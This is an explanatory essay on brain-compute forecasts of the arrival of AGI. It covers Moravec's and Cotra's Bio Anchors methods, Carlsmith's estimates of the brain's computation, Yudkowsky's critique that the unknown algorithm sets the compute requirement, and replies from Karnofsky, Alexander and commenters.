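# The argument that brain-compute forecasts of AGI always put it a few decades away

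## How a brain-compute forecast works, and who is arguing

A brain-compute forecast predicts the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. The forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain performs, or how much it took to produce one, and then estimates when computers will supply that amount. The roboticist Hans Moravec published a well-known forecast in 1988, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil followed in the 2000s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a far more elaborate version, usually called Bio Anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AGI since the 1990s, replied in December 2021 that the approach has never worked and never will. He argued that it puts AGI a few decades away whenever somebody tries it, and that nobody can use the brain to work out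 how much computation an unknown algorithm will need.

### Measuring computation

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. It measures speed, while a FLOP count measures the total amount of computation, as with litres per second and litres.

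*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) mentions two machines of the time for scale. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, reaches roughly 10^14 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, reaches about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or some 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a day.

Numbers this large and uncertain are easiest to compare by their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so Fugaku is between three and four orders of magnitude faster than the V100. When somebody in this debate admits to being "off by an order of magnitude", they mean their estimate was ten times too high or too low.

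Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computation, and they disagree about the pace. The blogger Scott Alexander went through the estimates in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the dispute. Some versions of the law have the price halving every eighteen months, but the more recent pace was a halving every three or four years. Cotra assumed two and a half years. Computation gets ten times cheaper in five years if the price halves every eighteen months, but that takes nearly twelve years if the price halves every three and a half.

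Training an AI system takes much more computation than running it. Developers of modern systems feed a neural network enormous numbers of examples and adjust its internal settings, called parameters, a little at a time until it does well, rather than writing out the rules it will follow. Each adjustment requires running the network, so the computation adds up. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned from about five million games. Alexander estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on a computer good enough to run it would take tens to hundreds of years.

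Moravec and Kurzweil based their forecasts on the computation it takes to run a brain, and Cotra based hers on the computation it takes to train something like one. Carlsmith thought her choice, besides giving a larger number, partly addressed an old objection to these forecasts, that fast hardware is useless without the right software and nobody knows how to write that software. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody could have written directly, so an estimate of training computation at least begins to account for what it would take to produce the missing software.

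### The recipe

A brain-compute forecast has three steps. The forecaster first chooses a biological quantity and estimates it, most simply the number of operations per second in a human brain. Then she extends the historical trend in available computing power into the future. Finally, she finds the year in which the trend reaches the biological quantity and takes that year as the date of AGI, or at least as the centre of a range of dates.

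The arithmetic fits in one line. If the forecaster thinks AGI needs R FLOP/s, if computers supply A FLOP/s in the starting year, and if computing power grows tenfold every D years, then

arrival year = starting year + D × log₁₀(R / A).

The logarithm just counts the orders of magnitude between what computers can do and what they need to do.

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster in 2000 believes that the brain performs 10^16 FLOP/s. The fastest computer at the time performs 10^12 FLOP/s, and the fastest computers become ten times faster every five years. Closing the gap of four orders of magnitude takes 20 years, so she forecasts that computers will match the brain in 2020. If the brain actually performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the date moves to 2025, and if it performs 10^15, the date moves to 2015. A tenfold error, which would ruin most other engineering estimates, puts her forecast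 off by only five years.

This tolerance for error is much of the method's appeal, since a forecaster who cannot estimate the brain's computing power to within a factor of a hundred can still, apparently, name the decade. The forecast is much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate, because they apply to every order of magnitude in the gap between computers and the brain. If computers take eight years to become ten times faster, the same forecaster, using the same brain estimate, should have predicted 2032.

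Neither kind of error affects the last step's assumption that a computer able to match the brain's operations will come with a program that uses them equally well. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this assumption needed support and offered further arguments for it. Cotra dealt with it partly by counting the computation needed for training and partly by letting the requirement fall over time as researchers find better methods. In her version, available computing power rises until it meets the falling requirement. Yudkowsky accepts that the two will meet some day, but denies that anybody knows how much computing power will be required at a given date.

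### Why estimates of the brain differ so much

Even the first step, estimating how much computing power it takes to match the brain, is hard. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, took up the question because it wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, investigated it for the foundation and consulted more than thirty experts. He concluded that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is plausibly enough to match what the brain does. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%.

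So the range he found most plausible covers four orders of magnitude. For the invented forecaster above, the two ends of that range give dates twenty years apart.

Most of the range comes from counting signals. Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, pass electrical pulses to one another through junctions called synapses. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith started from about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He assumed each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 pulses arrive at synapses every second. If a simple model of each arriving pulse takes 1 FLOP and a more careful one takes 100, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modelling whether it fires, which gives the same range across 10^11 neurons.

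The main difficulty is estimating how much computation each pulse requires. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron in a living, behaving animal turns its inputs into its output, and they often do not know what task a group of cells is performing, so nobody can say which biological details a model may leave out. A detailed neural-network model of a single neuron, scaled up to the whole brain, could suggest a figure near 10^21. But neurons are noisy and many do nearly the same thing, so a model that follows each one separately may do a great deal of unnecessary computation. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing, though he stressed how unsettled the science is.

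Carlsmith also tried working from a part of the brain whose job people think they understand. The usual choice, which Moravec had also used, is the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec took its job to be detecting edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second. But the retina also anticipates movement, adjusts to the light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output use something like 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling up from the retina to the brain by mass, volume, energy use or number of cells or synapses multiplies these figures by anywhere from a thousand to a million. Moravec's figure then gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, so the two ranges don't overlap even though both start from the retina. Carlsmith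 was unsure of the larger figures and treated them as only weak evidence that his main range was too low.

Carlsmith's figures are compute budgets that should be big enough, given the right software, but may be larger than necessary. He compared the exercise to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but not how few would do, because its builders may have wasted most of them. The figures don't account for other limits such as memory, or for how hard the software is to find.

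In 2020 the supercomputer Fugaku was already faster than the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so by the simplest version of the forecast, computers had matched the brain's computing power. Fugaku was not intelligent, and nobody knew what program would have made it so.

### The people and the order of events

Carlsmith published in September 2020, and Cotra had drawn on his analysis for her own report. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled working on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, so she began three months after the release of GPT-2 and finished a month after that of GPT-3. She posted it on the web forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020. With its appendices it runs to over 200 pages, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. She presented it as a draft and warned, in *Draft report on AI timelines*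 (Cotra, 2020), that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect the foundation's institutional view.

She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as AGI. Her median date was about 2050, so she thought it as likely as not to have arrived by then. Most people in the dispute use the two terms interchangeably, but their dates are not always for the same event.

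When Alexander reviewed the dispute, he estimated Open Philanthropy's resources at $20 billion and guessed that it held most of the money in AI safety. Yudkowsky had a stake in the dispute too, since his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, could receive grants from the foundation.

Yudkowsky made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in December 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, answered on 23 December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, defending Cotra's report as a way to put limits on the date of AGI rather than pinpoint it. Cotra also replied to Yudkowsky, as did Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had helped her with the report, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who had commented on drafts of Carlsmith's report. Alexander published his review in February 2022 and took a position somewhere between the two sides.

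The argument then went fairly quiet until 20 December 2025, when Yudkowsky returned to it in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He asked insiders for evidence against his belief that mistaken forecasts had steered OpenPhil's grants. In the comments, he called his 2021 critique "clearly correct in retrospect", and several people disagreed. In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributed most of the forecast's error to one badly estimated number.

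### Yudkowsky's invented speakers

Yudkowsky wrote his 2021 post as a play, which people who quote from it sometimes forget. A character named Eliezer argues with "Moravec" in 1988, "Somebody on the Internet" around 2006 and "OpenPhil" in 2020. Yudkowsky wrote all of their lines, and he labels some of the speeches "Imaginary Moravec" and "Imaginary OpenPhil". He points out that he was eight years old in 1988 and never had the conversation with Moravec. Another character, Humbali, keeps asking "what if you're wrong?" and represents nobody in particular. Yudkowsky adds at the end that Open Philanthropy does not argue the way Humbali does.

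Two real people also appear among the invented ones. Yudkowsky recalls an exchange with Kurzweil at a talk around 2004. He also paraphrases a comment that Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy researcher, made on an earlier draft.

The lines Yudkowsky invented for "OpenPhil" do not always match what the real people thought. "OpenPhil" calls Moravec's estimate a predictable and vast underestimate and hints that it came from wishful thinking. Karnofsky denied that he or Cotra saw it that way and called Moravec's forecast impressive for its time. "OpenPhil" also talks as though Cotra's forecast depended on AGI coming from today's training methods, and Karnofsky answered with passages in which she had considered other routes. When the character Eliezer argues that the model would have made bad predictions about the history of AI, "OpenPhil" objects that it fits the past well, and Eliezer asks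 how. In place of an answer, Yudkowsky wrote only that he could not predict what they would say.

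## Yudkowsky's case that the unknown algorithm sets the compute requirement

Yudkowsky disputed how Moravec got from computing power to a date for AGI. He did not dispute Moravec's graph of computing power, which turned out to be nearly right, and he was willing to accept Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power for the sake of argument. But the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much hardware they need at that level of knowledge, and Moravec had no figures for either.

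### Three factors and one graph

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote that the date of AGI depends on three factors. The first, available computing power, is easy to measure and has risen steadily. The second, knowledge of cognition and algorithms, also rises, but nobody has a sensible way to measure it, and he thought counting scientific papers would be silly. He wrote that "we know almost nothing" about the third, the computing power needed to build AGI at any given level of knowledge.

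He doesn't mean "product" in the sense of multiplication. Let H(t) be the computing power a project can get hold of in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the computing power that somebody with knowledge K needs to build AGI. AGI becomes possible in the first year for which

H(t) ≥ R(K(t)).

Available computing power (H) rises over time, and the computing power AGI requires (R) falls as knowledge (K) grows, so Yudkowsky was happy to predict that the two would cross eventually. To predict the year, he would have needed a graph of K over time and another of R against K, and nobody has either. He compared Moravec's work on the retina to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

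R(K(t)) is a single falling line, so a forecaster who knows its height today and its slope can find the crossing without knowing what people will learn. Cotra estimated the height from biology and the slope from past progress in algorithms. So Yudkowsky's objection to her forecast depends on whether the height can be estimated from biology, and whether the slope is steady enough to extend for decades.

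Both matter a great deal. Suppose everybody agrees that available computing power grows tenfold every five years. The table uses invented inputs to show how many years it would take for that power to reach what AGI would need, for different gaps between the two today.

| Gap today | Requirement never falls | Falls tenfold every 8 years | Falls tenfold every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 20 years | 12 years | 8 years |
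| 8 orders of magnitude | 40 years | 25 years | 15 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 60 years | 37 years | 23 years |

The same hardware graph produces all nine answers, and they run from eight years to sixty.

The method can tolerate a poor estimate of the brain's operations per second, but that doesn't help if they are the wrong thing to measure. Yudkowsky reckons that the training Cotra had in mind would use ten trillion times as much computation as the single brain that earlier forecasters relied on, even though both quantities come from biology.

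He also made the point with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, that the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. If this were exactly true, we would know that the danger was growing but not when the Earth would end, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is now. Someone could claim that it is 200 and that the smartest people alive have an IQ of about 190, then correctly calculate that the ten-point gap will close in fifteen years, but the 200 would be made up.

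This part of the argument is valid, because even a reliable trend can't produce a date without a starting point. The joke can't show that the brain is as arbitrary a starting point as the 200, so Yudkowsky needed another argument for that.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky argued that if an AGI's use of a resource could generally be inferred from the brain's, the inference should work for energy as well as for computation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, which they could already do in the 1940s.

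The obvious objection to the energy comparison is that computers use energy in a completely different way from brains. Yudkowsky replied that they will use computation in a completely different way too. People can see that the energy comparison fails because they know something about how neurons and chips use energy. Neurons burn food to pump ions back across their membranes, while chips switch currents with transistors. People don't know how the brain uses its computation, and they know even less about how the first AGI will use its own. This ignorance makes the computation comparison look better than it is, but as Yudkowsky put it, "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock."

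Learning more about the brain's computation narrows the range for R in the crossing condition only if there is some reason to think the two are related. Without such a reason, Carlsmith could have narrowed his range for the brain's compute from four orders of magnitude to one, and the date of AGI would have been just as uncertain.

Yudkowsky also thought that anybody who learned the details of both the brain and the first AGI would see how different they were and drop the comparison, and that people who could foresee this should drop it now. This doesn't follow without another premise, because methods that work very differently can still need about the same amount of compute. Merge sort and quicksort put a list in order in quite different ways, but each typically makes about 20 to 30 million comparisons on a list of a million items. Insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time,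 makes about 250 billion. So knowing that two methods differ doesn't tell us whether they need nearly the same compute or whether one needs ten thousand times more.

Karnofsky answered the argument about power in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if the world were like this:

- There was a reasonable way to measure power that left out waste and counted only the power doing useful computation.
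- AI seemed to get systematically better as this useful power increased.
- AI's use of power was only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
- AI was only now starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which were probably important in evolution and which nobody had managed to program by writing out precise rules.
- AI had started to show insect-like abilities at around the time it was using an insect's amount of power.
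- Nobody had a clearly better measure with similar properties.

The list describes computation as Karnofsky saw it in 2021, but power doesn't fit several of its items. Computers passed 20 watts long before they could recognise speech, and computation is the better measure because extra power is mainly used to do more computation. Karnofsky also had a more general reason for treating the two differently. He thought human scientists were more likely to match the brain's efficiency in using computation, which depends on software, than its efficiency in using power, which depends on hardware. Even then, he wanted the forecast to be one tool among others, not the source of his probabilities.

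Energy has indeed turned out to be a poor guide. A brain running on 20 watts for thirty years uses about 5 megawatt-hours. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote that brains need orders of magnitude less energy than today's AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime.

So Karnofsky can accept that the 20-watt forecast is absurd without giving up his own. Yudkowsky's example refutes the general rule that an AGI will use about as much of any resource as a brain does. Karnofsky's forecast relies on computation being a special case, not on that rule, and developers who used more computation had in fact been getting better systems.

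But Karnofsky's conditions are not enough to support a date. If AI improves whenever it gets more computation, then computation matters, but how much will be enough remains an open question. Only the comparison with insects bears on that question. If AI matches an insect's abilities with about as much computation as an insect uses, it may match a human's abilities with about as much as a human uses. Karnofsky gave no figures for insects in his reply.

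Yudkowsky had used spiders to argue the opposite. In the 1988 part of his dialogue, the imaginary Moravec argues that evolution has no foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain shouldn't find it that hard to work out how to use it. Yudkowsky answers that, if so, the supercomputers of the time should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders. AI's failure to match spiders in 1988 is consistent with its roughly matching insects by 2021, since hardware and knowledge both improved in between. For the same reason, we can't tell from the insects alone which of the two had been holding AI back.

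### Knowledge as a ratchet

Yudkowsky thought that one thing about R was predictable: it falls. Knowledge, in his phrase, is "a ratchet that usually only turns one way".

His example is an estimate he remembers from around 2006. Someone on the internet had added up all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI was a very long way off. Yudkowsky says he found the number ridiculously large. He hadn't foreseen that researchers would settle on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters by which developers now train neural networks. But he thought re-running evolution was what you would do if you had no idea how to design a mind, and that somebody would find a method that needed less computation before anybody had enough computing power to do it. He likewise thought researchers would look for something faster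 and less computationally demanding than gradient descent on brain-sized networks, and that three decades was plenty of time to find it.

At any time there is a set of known methods that would produce AGI given enough computing power, and R is the amount of computation needed by the least demanding one. As people learn more, they add methods to the set and hardly ever remove any, and adding a method can't raise R. So if a forecaster has correctly estimated today's R and AGI arrives later, it will take at most that much computation and probably less. This is close to a matter of logic, and it holds even if nobody knows what the new methods will be.

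Yudkowsky suggested that people who insisted on biological numbers think of the compute requirement as falling as knowledge grows, from the compute evolution used, when people know nothing, towards the compute needed to run a single brain. He said gradient descent had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. He didn't believe in either number, and said his own reference point was an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. He also warned readers not to derive a date by guessing how fast the requirement would fall.

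There are two places where the ratchet needs help before it can show that Cotra's date was too late.

If the method behind Cotra's compute estimate would never produce AGI at any scale, then the estimate doesn't measure the compute AGI needs and could be too low. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level of a GPT-4 and "not much better". His fictional "OpenPhil" then asks how he can be sure the estimate is too high if the method might not work. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that". He maintained that the biological estimate told us very little about the date of AGI and, separately, from his own view of AI, that Open Philanthropy's dates were too late. In December 2025, in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he summed up his old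 reply to Cotra in much the same way: "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if she insisted on a direction, her dates were too late. A reader who doesn't share his view of AI can't tell from the critique whether her dates are too early or too late.

"OpenPhil" raised the same problem with Moravec's forecast, asking why Yudkowsky's reasoning wouldn't have led Moravec to conclude in 1988 that engineers would beat biology and AGI would arrive before 2010. Yudkowsky admitted that the criticism had some weight, and that as a teenager he had spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. The ratchet still holds, because in 1988 nobody had a method that would produce AGI with 10^13 operations per second. Moravec's number was therefore not the compute requirement of a known method, and there was no reason to expect more knowledge to push the real requirement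 below it by any particular date.

Yudkowsky and Cotra also disagreed about how fast the compute requirement falls. Cotra's forecast already assumed that the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years, so new knowledge changes her date only if it lowers the requirement faster than that. Yudkowsky thought it would, because researchers would find different ways of using computation instead of speeding up the one she had in mind. He argued that her rate would look absurd if extrapolated back through the history of AI.

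Karnofsky doubted that a new approach would come so soon. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been among the main contenders throughout the field's history. If AI had changed direction more often before 2012, this was probably because it was making less progress. He thought new approaches were a distinct possibility, but that it was "off" to expect confidently that one would dominate by 2040. Under the ratchet, the compute requirement can't rise, so the disagreement is about how quickly it will fall.

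### Whether a mind needs as much computation as a brain

Yudkowsky was confident that somebody who knew how to build a mind could match a human using fewer operations per second than the brain puts to good use. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only around a hundred sequential steps on any task it finishes at the speed of perception. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast serial chip can imitate many slow parallel parts, but many slow parts can't generally imitate a long serial computation, so a chip should need fewer operations than a brain for some tasks. Precise hardware can likewise imitate noisy hardware more easily than the reverse. Evolution has also had little time to refine general intelligence. An enzyme that cells have relied on for over 1.5 billion years may be almost perfectly efficient, but he estimated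 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the physical limit on computation at its temperature.

That last comparison started a long argument about energy in the comments. One commenter pointed out that cells copy DNA using not much more than the Landauer bound, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, and argued that neurons, which signal at only about three times the voltage of background noise, might not be far off either. Yudkowsky replied that a computer which pumps thousands of ions across a membrane to send a signal can't be near the limit when it could send a photon down a fibre. Open Philanthropy had asked physicists about this while Carlsmith was working on his report. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the Landauer limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). David Wolpert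 expected the signals that travel along neurons to be very far from it, though he said some processes in cells come close (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). The argument continued in later posts, with *Brain Efficiency* on one side and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* on the other.

Other commenters objected that R depends on how many operations a task takes, not on how much energy each one uses. One gave the example of multiplying two four-digit numbers. A neuron may use less energy each time it fires than a transistor uses each time it switches, but the brain needs vastly more firings than a calculator needs switches, because it has to imitate a calculator using parts that suit other jobs. The brain could therefore be close to the physical limit on energy per operation and still take far more steps than it needs. *Brain Efficiency* lists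 software efficiency as a separate measure and doesn't directly address it.

If Yudkowsky is right, the brain sets an upper limit on the compute needed to run AGI only for people who know everything about building one, since the brain is one design that runs on that much compute. Forecasters need to know how much compute AGI would take with the knowledge people have in a given year, and the brain sets no upper limit on that. So his claim about efficiency doesn't by itself imply that AGI will arrive sooner, and his case against dating AGI by the brain would hold even if that claim were wrong.

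### More anchors and wider intervals

Cotra used several biological quantities, gave each a probability, and got a wide spread of dates. When "OpenPhil" brings this up, Yudkowsky returns to the mad scientists. Someone could find five ways to guess the IQ of the cleverest person alive and three ways to estimate the IQ it takes to destroy the Earth, put wide intervals around all of them, and combine the distributions. He says the result would still be nonsense, though if the bets were spread widely enough, one of them might be right by luck.

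This reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Averaging several estimates cancels their independent errors but leaves any error they share. If the shared error is assuming that biology has any bearing on R, adding more biological estimates doesn't help. Widening the interval doesn't fix this either, because people still treat its middle as the best guess. Yudkowsky thought that a long list of caveats made things worse, because readers would trust the estimate more after seeing them. He wanted the caveats to lead people to discard the whole calculation.

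Yudkowsky also argues that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a wide distribution centred thirty years away. His character Humbali holds that anyone who might be wrong should spread out their probabilities, which pushes their median later. Yudkowsky asks him to consider someone whose median is 50,000 years away. That person's distribution is far wider than any in Bio Anchors, but it puts only about 1% on AGI arriving in the next thousand years, and Humbali has to admit that this sounds overconfident. Someone can therefore be very unsure when AGI will arrive and still be very sure that it won't arrive within a thousand years. Cotra's distribution can't be assumed to be the humble choice just because it is wide, and it needs evidence like any other.

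None of this shows that the biological numbers share a fatal mistake. It shows what follows if they do. One commenter asked why it wasn't useful to pin down how much computation a brain uses even if nobody knew how efficiently AI would use computation by comparison, since that was just another quantity you could be uncertain about. A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Let B be the computation the forecaster takes from biology, and let G be the number of times more (or fewer) that the first AGI needs. Then R = G × B, and in orders of magnitude

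log₁₀ R = log₁₀ B + log₁₀ G.

Suppose the uncertainties in B and G are independent. If G is uncertain by about ten orders of magnitude, reducing the uncertainty in B from four orders of magnitude to one reduces the uncertainty in R only from about 10.8 to 10.0, so years of neuroscience would have barely improved the estimate. If G is uncertain by only two orders of magnitude, the same improvement halves the uncertainty in R, from 4.5 to 2.2. By calling the key unknown, Yudkowsky is in effect claiming that G could be almost anything.

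### Assuming that nature and technology differ by the same amount everywhere

One way to estimate G is to look at other things that both nature and engineers have made. If engineers' versions tend to need, say, a hundred times as much of some resource as nature's versions across many kinds of object, it's reasonable to guess that the same will hold for minds, and the forecaster can multiply the biological figure by a hundred. Bio Anchors draws on a comparison of this sort. The simplest example is its estimate based on evolution, where Cotra considers the hypothesis that our methods for designing minds will be about as efficient as natural selection, which makes G equal to one.

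In December 2025 a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* picked out this assumption as the weak point. The commenter, who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley funded by Open Philanthropy, was defending Bio Anchors as a bad way to predict AGI but better than the alternatives. Yudkowsky had argued that people do things completely differently from nature. The commenter replied that somebody had tried Bio Anchors' style of reasoning on a few cases where the answer was known, and "it seems like it kinda sorta works", but admitted that the argument was "kind of crazy" in an absolute sense. Relying on it means believing that, at any given time, the gap between natural and artificial things is about the same in every domain. The support for that was an eight-page document, which the commenter called small and fragile.

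The commenter then said what would make the claim more believable. Someone would have to specify which measurements it covers, since it can't hold for all of them. The document explained how its measurements were chosen, but the commenter didn't feel able to repeat the exercise and get the same choices. Someone would also have to justify how Cotra applied the claim to AI, for instance by explaining why she compared the size of the brain with the size of a neural network rather than comparing the computation that trains each. The estimates would need to be more precise and more numerous, and the same pattern should appear in both 1950 and 2000.

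The last test requires the gaps to be equal across domains in both 1950 and 2000, which means technology must have gained on nature at the same rate in all of them. Computing has become cheaper by many orders of magnitude since 1950, and hardly anything else has come close, so anyone who included computing in the comparison would have to choose the measurements very carefully to make the rates match.

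The commenter also sketched why the assumption might still be true. Evolution and human engineers both search through enormous numbers of possible designs, and both are probably far from the best ones. The quality of the designs they find might then depend mostly on how powerful the search is and hardly at all on what they are designing. If so, the gap would reflect the difference between the two searchers and would be similar for any property that both optimize. The commenter offered this as a speculative theory that somebody would still have to develop.

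Alexander defended a weaker but more believable claim in his 2022 review. He assumed that natural and artificial things are usually within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency, and that computation drives progress fairly reliably, and he concluded that Cotra's report deserved some weight. If "a few" means three in either direction, the range covers six orders of magnitude. If computing power grows tenfold every five years, the earliest and latest dates are then thirty years apart. An assumption this loose can support a preference for some decades over others, but to pick out a date near the middle, a forecaster needs the efficiency gap to be much more uniform than Alexander assumed.

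Yudkowsky also needs a premise to say that a biological number should have no influence at all on what we expect. He has to believe that the gap varies so much from case to case that knowing it for a hundred other things would tell us nothing about minds. Adam Shimi, who wrote a long reconstruction of Yudkowsky's views, argued for this under Karnofsky's reply. He said that evolution and human research take different paths through the space of possible designs, and that anyone using one path to predict the other has to show that they are connected. Another commenter answered that they clearly are, because people who build neural networks study brains and copy ideas from them. Karnofsky accepted that the comparisons were loose and that the argument needed some shared intuitions, which he found reasonable. But he didn't think that pointing out a difference between two processes was enough to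 defeat a guess about how much computation one of them would need.

Open Philanthropy might have settled the question by collecting more cases. If a few dozen gaps had all fallen within a factor of a hundred of one another, the brain would be a useful guide, but if they had been scattered over ten orders of magnitude, Yudkowsky would be right to ignore it. The commenter who raised the problem in 2025 didn't blame Open Philanthropy for stopping at eight pages, since it would have been a lot of work and many of the few people able to do it had better things to do.

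## How the Bio Anchors report reaches a date around 2050

Nobody knew in 2020 how an AI's use of computation would compare with a brain's. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made six guesses, gave each a probability, and worked out when somebody could afford the computation each one implied. To do this, she also had to estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much anybody would spend on it.

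### The 2020 compute requirement

Cotra first asked how much computation it would have taken to train a transformative model using only the algorithms and network designs of 2020. This "2020 compute requirement" is hypothetical, since nobody could have paid for most of the amounts she considered. She assumed that researchers would have two to five years to work out how to do the training, along with all the data and simulated environments they needed. She accounted for algorithmic progress after 2020 separately.

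Cotra defined a transformative model as one that could raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%. Such a model would have to replace people in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering, and she thought either would require it to learn unfamiliar things about as efficiently as a person does. Alexander noted in his Astral Codex Ten review that she thought a collection of interacting systems might be more likely than a single model, but the cost of a single training run is much easier to estimate.

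### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra put 65% of her probability on anchors that start from a neural network about the size of a brain. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, which she multiplied by ten because the network designs of 2020 were less efficient. She based this adjustment partly on Christiano's short comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the technologies typically used ten to a thousand times as much energy. She also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain and seemed to her about as impressive, though Alexander questioned what ability the two were being compared on.

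This gave her a network that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of processing equivalent to one second of human thought, however long the hardware takes.

Next Cotra needed the number of parameters, because bigger networks need more training data. A typical network uses 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it turns an input into an output. She estimated that a model working at human speed would have to do this 0.1 to 10 times a second. She based this on how often each synapse in the brain receives a signal (between once every ten seconds and twice a second), how fast people talk (about 2.5 words a second) and how quickly fighter pilots react (in about a tenth of a second). Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, from which she took a central figure of about 30. The network would then have about 3 × 10^14 parameters,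 slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and nearly two thousand times as many as GPT-3.

Her formula for the cost of training it was

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α).

Here F is the computation per subjective second, H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The part in brackets is the number of examples the network needs. It comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of training networks of many sizes. In one worked example Cotra used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

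Cotra called H the effective horizon length, meaning how long a model must work on an example before its performance can be judged. A model learning to predict the next word of a text can be scored immediately, so an example can be very short. A model learning to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone could judge its work. H was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She divided this range into three bands, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and made each band a separate anchor.

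Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. AlphaStar played about 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it much more data-efficient, so Cotra doubted that anyone would soon hand-design an algorithm that learned as quickly as a person. She thought they would more likely use gradient descent to find a network with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection had produced brains that learn quickly over generations that typically lasted months or years, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models was the better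 learner.

Putting the central values into the formula for a horizon of one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, gives

10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP.

She worked with whole ranges of values instead of single ones, and her median came out at about 10^38.

The horizon could also be much shorter. People can reward a model immediately for actions they expect to help later, as adults reward children for doing homework. Researchers can also train the model on the short steps of a long piece of reasoning. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 learned to defeat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about twenty, because its very good short-range fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Several researchers told Cotra it was plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the computation used in training. She thought some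 combination of these would probably shorten the horizon from months to hours or days, so she gave the medium-horizon anchor her highest probability, 30%.

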